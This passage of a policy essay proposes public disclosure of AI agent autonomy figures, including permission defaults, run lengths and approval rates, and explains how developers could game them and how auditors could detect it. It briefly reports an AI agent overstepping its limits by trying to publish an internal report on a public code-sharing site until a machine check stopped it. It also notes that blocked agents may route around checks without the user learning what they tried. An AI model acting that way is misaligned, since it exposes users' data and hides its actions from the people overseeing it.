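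A duty to report trends on a regular schedule produces figures even when nothing has gone wrong. California set a precedent when, for years, it required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person took over, with mixed results.

### A one-page form

"Each release" needs a definition before anyone can design a form for it. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.207 on July 10 to above 2.1.300 by early December, which is four or five versions a week. A form for each would waste time. A better rule would require one whenever a developer changes the default model or a default permission, and at least once a quarter. The New York law allows developers to put their transparency report inside a larger document such as a system card, so the form could go there too when a new model comes out.

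The table shows the form filled in twice for Claude Code, using only figures Anthropic has published. The first column draws mainly on the February 2026 study, and the second covers the change of default in August.

| Field | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the definitions | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Period and sessions covered | Late September 2025 to mid-February 2026, interactive sessions | Mostly June 2026, interactive sessions |
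| Delegated share of tasks | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Median run | About 45 seconds (whole turns) | **Missing** |
| 99.9th percentile run | About 42 minutes (whole turns), after a peak above 45 | **Missing** |
| Actions per run, median and 99.9th percentile | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Default permissions | Ask before edits, most commands and network access | **Changed:** allow edits in the project folder, machine check for most commands and network access |
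| Sessions without human approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for the most experienced | 25% start with permission checks off |
| Permission prompts approved | 93%, from a separate article | 97% |
| Turns interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | **Missing** |
| User mix | Number of users doubled from January, share of new users missing | **Missing** |
| Changes in method | None, since this was the first study | New measure of sessions without approval |

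Seven of the twelve rows in the August column are empty, and only the default permissions and the approval rate can be compared directly with February. The figures for sessions without approval measure different things. The February figures describe groups of users and count sessions in which every action ran without approval, while the August figure covers all users and counts sessions that started in one particular mode. A reader who missed this might conclude that the share had fallen from 40% to 25%. A definition number beside each figure would have made the difference clear.

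A figure can also fit neither form. Anthropic's published average for users' share of planning decisions covers October 2025 to April 2026, so it doesn't belong in either column.

Anthropic could probably fill most of the gaps from its telemetry, though the delegated share would take more work.

Anthropic could fill in only a shorter form for agents that other companies build on its models. In its February sample of almost a million tool calls, it estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, which is probably an overestimate, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Because 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, the form should give the number as well as the share.

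### Objections and replies

Companies will probably object first that the figures are trade secrets, and some plausibly are. Total agent runtime and the number of active users would reveal a good deal to competitors about sales and computing costs. Percentages and run lengths would reveal much less, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already published many such figures voluntarily. For totals, a developer could publish an index that starts at 100 in the baseline quarter and give the real numbers only to a public body. The New York law offers a model for the remaining cases. It lets a developer remove trade secrets from a published document, but the developer must describe and justify the removals as far as secrecy allows and keep the full version for five years.

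Outsiders can't check figures that developers report confidentially. The same law requires large developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. From 2028 the state will publish a yearly report with anonymized and combined information about incidents. Developers could report usage figures the same way, but if everything were confidential, researchers would be no better off than they are now. The one-page form should therefore be public by default, with exceptions for individual rows.

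User privacy is a stronger objection to disclosing some indicators than others. Counting minutes, actions and clicks does not require reading what people typed, but labeling tasks as delegated or advisory does, even if a model does the reading and the company sees only totals. A developer can limit the intrusion by labeling a small random sample and publishing no figures for groups below a minimum size.

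Minimum sizes matter most for the longest runs. In a product with 10,000 runs a month, the ten above the 99.9th percentile could all belong to one customer. The product's developer should publish the 99th percentile instead, which has 100 runs above it.

The burden would be heavier for small firms than for large ones, and lawmakers have tended to exempt small firms. The amended New York law imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This revenue threshold replaced an earlier test based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's July amendments give somewhat larger firms several kinds of relief previously limited to small ones.

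Usage would be a better threshold for tracking drift than revenue or computing power. A company that builds a popular agent on someone else's model may never have trained a large model itself, so the New York law would not cover it however many people used its product. A usage threshold could make the form compulsory for any product with more than, say, a million unattended runs a month. A company of that size already keeps logs to run its service, and once its analysts have written the queries, repeating them each quarter takes little work. Smaller companies could publish just the table of default permissions, which needs no usage data.

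The strongest objection is that standards would be premature. There is no agreed definition of a delegated task, and one written into law in 2027 could be obsolete by 2028. Bengio and colleagues find that practices for managing agents' risks vary considerably in maturity. Some are well established, with tools that work across products, but managing several agents that work together is still a research problem. A sensible disclosure form would start with quantities that any harness can count, such as minutes, actions and approvals, and leave out measures of how a team of agents divides its work until researchers know how to define them.

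Waiting for complete standards has drawbacks too. The EU gave late standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows one group of those rules delayed by a full year. Waiting also loses the baseline, because a company can't measure how people used a product once it has deleted the logs. Numbered definitions avoid most of the problem, because a public body can revise them as it learns and keep the data series continuous by using both the old and new versions for one period.

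### Why reporting differs from requiring approval

Anthropic argues in its February study that "it's too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". It points out that experienced users interrupt the agent instead of approving each action, and concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

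Anthropic has an interest in arguing against compulsory approvals, because it sells an agent that is more useful with fewer of them. The evidence also comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic cautions that users may be slower to stop approving each step in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer, for example, can't run a test suite before an agent files documents with a court. The argument is therefore strong for code but weaker for law or medicine.

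It is still a good argument against a general approval rule. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have made auto mode the default in August, even though its machine check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. European law mostly avoids this mistake, because Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but lets the company decide how. The main exception is remote biometric identification. Outside some police and border work, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

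Under a duty to report, Anthropic could still have made the same change, but it would have had to mark the new default on the form and report changes in run length, interruptions and the delegated share in the following quarters. Readers could then have judged whether people were monitoring the agent or had stopped paying attention. Anthropic's own standard, that people should be in a position to intervene, cannot be applied without such figures.

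If officials treat every rise in an indicator as a fault, reporting can become indirect regulation, and developers would have good reason to resist it. The law could reduce this risk by stating that a higher figure is not a violation. It could also require one more line on the form. When an indicator passes the company's own review threshold, the company would state whether it held a review, who signed it and what they decided. A company could still choose to give its product more autonomy, but someone would have to sign the decision.

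## How disclosed indicators can be gamed

Once developers publish figures on autonomy, they have a reason to care how the figures look, and the figures tend to become less reliable. This pattern is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved in step with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes the popular version of the law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

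In the 2000s, England's hospitals faced targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled operations to free up staff, and some kept patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they had been.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, each of which could affect an autonomy indicator.

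| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure only partly tracks the goal | The product with the shortest runs may simply have the fastest model |
| Extremal | The relationship fails at extreme values | People who answer five prompts a day may read them all, but not people who answer 200 |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal | Careful users answer more prompts, but extra prompts don't make users careful |
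| Adversarial | Someone exploits the measure on purpose | A developer makes its agent ask needless questions so that runs look shorter |

Optimizing a measure can be useless or harmful to the underlying goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that harm is more likely when the measure and the goal sometimes differ by a very large amount.

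### California's disengagement reports

California provides the closest precedent for a published autonomy indicator. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads had to report each year how often the autonomous mode switched off. The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a *disengagement* as a deactivation of that mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies also had to report each car's autonomous miles per month and, for each disengagement, the type of road, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language.

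Miles per disengagement, a metric for self-driving cars, resembles the number of actions an agent takes before a person steps in. Journalists soon used companies' disengagement reports to rank them. Fortune (2017), for example, used the reports to compare companies' progress in developing the cars, with Google's Waymo far ahead on miles driven. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, to one per 11,017 miles, and presented this as a sign that its cars were improving. A year later the figure was 13,219 miles, but according to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo now said that the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities.

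The companies' figures were never comparable, partly because each company decided what to count. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) describes the clearest case. Between April 2017 and June 2018, Apple's cars drove 24,604 autonomous miles with 76,557 disengagements, about three per mile. Apple then began to report only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It reported 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The reported rate of disengagements fell about 6,000-fold, probably almost entirely because of the new definition.

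The following year, Claims Journal reported that Apple had reached 118 miles per disengagement, up from one. Compared with the 2,005 miles, 118 would be a steep decline.

Companies also drove in different places. Cruise, owned by General Motors, did all its California testing in San Francisco, while others also used suburbs and freeways. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that a company could look good by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere.

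Companies did not have to report some kinds of driving. According to The Robot Report, Tesla had nothing to report on its "Full Self-Driving" system because the state treated it as driver assistance. Cars operating under a deployment permit were also exempt, so a company's most advanced service dropped out of the data once it was no longer a test. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's total driving between 2023 and September 2025 at 61.5 million miles. All test cars in California covered about 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

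Ranking self-driving companies by disengagements, such as manual takeovers, made those with cautious test drivers look worse. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users. Waymo's simulations, cited in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), suggest that only about one in five manual takeovers prevented a collision. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the rankings created an "odd incentive" for drivers to hesitate before taking over. If any did hesitate, the measure made testing more dangerous, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

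Skokan and Mareček (2025) found in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* that reported disengagements fell even as companies drove farther. They consider this a possible sign of better technology, but inconsistent reporting prevents a firm conclusion. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that AI systems generally face the same problem when people use monitoring data to rank products.

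New rules adopted in April 2026 end the disengagement reports after more than a decade. Companies must instead report total miles, system failures that make a test driver take over, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and hard braking during tests. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes them as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the regulation's own definition.

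Some of the new measures leave less room for judgment. A sensor can record hard braking, which means losing at least 3 meters per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A system failure is easier to dispute, since the company has to decide whether the technology failed or the driver was just being careful.

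Most of the new measures also cover deployed cars, which closes the largest gap. But the state no longer asks about precautionary takeovers, so it has lost its regular count of how often people step in. Anyone tracking autonomy needs that count, though a safety regulator may not.

### Honest changes and deliberate ones

Apple explained its new definition to the department, and it is reasonable to separate dangerous moments from routine ones. No one can tell from the figures alone whether Apple wanted better data or a better ranking. AI indicators have the same problem. Claude Code's many small requests distorted the delegated share that Anthropic measured, but nothing suggests that Anthropic designed the product that way to influence its statistics.

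A change counts as gaming if the developer made it because the indicator was being tracked. An honest change can make earlier and later figures just as hard to compare, so the immediate remedy in either case is to mark the break in the series and publish the figure with and without the change. Motive matters in deciding whether to penalize the developer and how closely auditors should check its next figures.

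A few patterns suggest gaming. Thomas and Uminsky describe how Soviet-era production targets made results cluster around the target. A Soviet factory director knew to exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, presumably because a large surplus would raise the next target. If several of a developer's user groups showed a rise of 1.9 points when a rise of 2 required a review, an auditor should look more closely.

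A developer could instead benefit from making its product look unusually autonomous in the first reported quarter, because a high baseline leaves more room for growth before a review. Using a baseline from before the developer knew about the reporting rules avoids this.

### How a developer could flatter each indicator

**Delegated share.** A developer could lower its published share by moving delegated work into a product that the figure doesn't cover, much as coding work moved from chat to agents. To detect this, an auditor can check how much of the company's total token output the figure covers. If coverage drops from 90% to 60%, the developer needs to explain why.

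The developer could also make delegated work look collaborative by rewriting the category definitions or by changing how its agent interacts with users. For example, if the agent starts every job by showing a plan and asking whether to go ahead, a labeling model might classify the exchange as refining a task together, although the person still hands over the whole job. Rewritten definitions can be detected by labeling the same sample under the old and new versions. To detect empty requests for approval, one can measure the user's share of planning decisions, which shouldn't rise when people only say yes.

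A developer can make its longest run look shorter by counting each subagent separately. Suppose an agent that used to work alone for three hours now passes the job to six subagents in turn, each of which takes half an hour. The reported longest run falls from 180 minutes to 30, though nobody has checked anything in between. Developers should therefore measure run length from one human input to the next, whichever agent is working. If the subagents work at the same time, the time between human inputs really does fall to about half an hour, and only total agent runtime shows that the amount of unattended work is unchanged.

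The clock described earlier stops when the agent asks a question, so empty check-ins can make runs look shorter than they are. An agent could ask "Continue?" every 20 minutes and carry on if nobody answered within two minutes. A whole night of unattended work would then appear as a series of 20-minute runs. A question should end a run only if a person answers it. People may answer without thinking, so the developer should also report how often an answer changed what the agent did next.

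**Default permissions.** A product could keep a strict default while its first screen offers a large button labeled "Work without interruptions". An auditor who left every setting alone, as the earlier procedure requires, would record that the product asks for approval, even if most new users had pressed the button. Anthropic already uses a similar invitation, a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode, though not to hide anything.

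A reviewer can check this by opening a second new account and accepting every suggestion the product makes. The difference between the two accounts shows how far the product steers people toward looser settings. The developer's figures for how many sessions start in each mode show how many people follow those suggestions.

**Confirmations.** A company could double its approval count, say from 40 to 80 a session, by making its agent also ask before reading each file. People catch fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, so the extra approvals would make the product less safe. Reporting approvals separately for actions that are hard to undo removes most of the incentive to add trivial prompts. Planting dangerous commands and recording the share that users catch would measure the harm.

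A developer could game the catch rate too by planting commands so destructive that almost anyone would refuse them. An outside body should write the planted items and keep them secret until the test.

### Whether a machine check counts as oversight

Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August 2026 is also open to dispute, even without any trickery, because it can be read as an increase in either oversight or autonomy.

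The machine check can be seen as more oversight because oversight is meant to stop harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did, and it didn't tire. It also examines commands that users' own broad rules used to allow. It is stricter than a person about some actions. For example, Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a company's secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

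The check can also bring a person in at the right moment. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. A person who approves everything by reflex is not really supervising.

The case that autonomy has increased starts with the person, who used to decide on each command and now decides on very few. Anthropic promotes the change as letting Claude work autonomously for longer. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to proceed, so the person may never learn what it tried. The check mainly screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, whereas a person reading the same commands might notice that Claude was solving the wrong problem.

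Replacing many reviewers with one also changes how errors spread. If attackers found a command that the machine check missed, it would probably miss the command for every user. Human review has a small advantage here. In the experiment, the testers blocked about 5% of the dangerous commands that the check allowed. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 users who saw a prompt for that command would refuse it, and any of them could raise the alarm.

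In the autonomy tiers from Hsu and colleagues, auto mode falls between tier 3 and tier 4, where an agent works without approval and software blocks forbidden actions. Autonomy therefore rose by one or two tiers for someone who had read every prompt and whose agent was at tier 2. It rose by at most one tier for someone who approved by reflex and so already had an agent at tier 3.

Both sides are right about something, because autonomy and safety are different quantities. Exercised autonomy rose because people check less, and protection against dangerous commands probably rose as well. Trouble starts when a developer combines the two in one figure, as an invented example shows:

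| How sessions start | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves actions | 75% | 15% |
| A machine check approves actions | 0% | 70% |
| Nothing checks actions | 25% | 15% |

The developer could truthfully report that unchecked sessions had fallen from 25% to 15%, even though sessions without human approval had risen from 25% to 85%. If a disclosure form asked only for the share of actions "reviewed", a company could replace every human reviewer with software and report no change.

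Developers should publish human approvals, machine checks and unchecked actions as separate figures and never add human and machine checks together. For machine checks, they should also report how often a person was told about a blocked action and how many dangerous commands planted as tests got through.

### Pressure to look more autonomous

Companies that sell agents may want some of these figures to look high, especially if they are considering a stock market listing, as OpenAI was in June. Companies that use agents can have the same incentive. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Meta introduced an internal leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranks teams by how many tokens they use. A team could climb it by giving agents pointless work, which would make the company appear to delegate more useful work than it does.

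Gaming an indicator can lead to fraud, as it did at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank treated the number of products each customer bought as a sign of lasting relationships, and pressed its staff to sell more. According to Thomas and Uminsky, that pressure and an unethical sales culture led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

A company that wanted to exaggerate autonomy could count idle time as agent runtime, take measurements just after a release while users are experimenting, or report token use after switching to a wordier model. It could also tell investors about agents that work for days while showing a regulator a 45-second median run, and both claims could be accurate.

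Disclosed indicators can be wrong in either direction. Total runtime and the number of delegated tasks are more likely to be overstated, because high figures help sales, while unapproved payments and deletions are more likely to be understated, because they invite complaints. A developer that uses an autonomy figure in advertising or investor documents should have to use the definition from its public disclosures or explain the difference.

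### Defenses

Several indicators are harder to game than one only if gaming one makes another look worse. Empty check-ins shorten both the median run and the longest runs, so publishing both gives no protection. Also publishing total runtime and the share of answers that changed the agent's work does give protection. Publishing the number of approvals alongside the catch rate helps too, because extra prompts raise the number of approvals but lower the catch rate.

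Definitions should change only at scheduled revisions, and the old and new versions should overlap for at least one full quarter that includes a release. In California, reporting both disengagements and system failures for a year would let researchers connect the old series to the new one.

Raw counts make later corrections possible. Outsiders could calculate Apple's disengagement rate before and after it changed its definition only because they had the miles and the number of disengagements for each period. A developer that reports 25% should also report the counts behind it, such as 2,500 of 10,000 sessions.

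For outside audits, Lin and colleagues recommend independent replication and controlled access to data instead of excluding the company. The auditor should also choose some of the dates the figures cover. If developers always reported figures for the same four weeks in October, one could delay a looser default until November. After the year ended, an auditor could catch this by picking two more weeks from it at random, if the developer had kept its logs.

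Numbers can also miss problems that reading would reveal. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts, and Cruise's Kyle Vogt suggested that regulators watch raw video from self-driving cars. For agents, an auditor could read a small random sample of sessions from consenting users to check whether the questions and approvals were meaningful.

Companies should not tie pay to these indicators. A manager whose bonus depends on agent use has a reason to loosen permissions, and one whose bonus depends on shorter runs has a reason to add check-ins that serve no purpose. The person who signs a review of rising autonomy should earn the same whatever they decide.

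Keeping published figures out of marketing is harder, because anyone can quote them. The California department's warnings against comparison didn't stop journalists or companies from ranking the results. A public table of AI products could at least discourage ranking by listing them alphabetically, giving no overall score, and showing how far each has moved from its own baseline.
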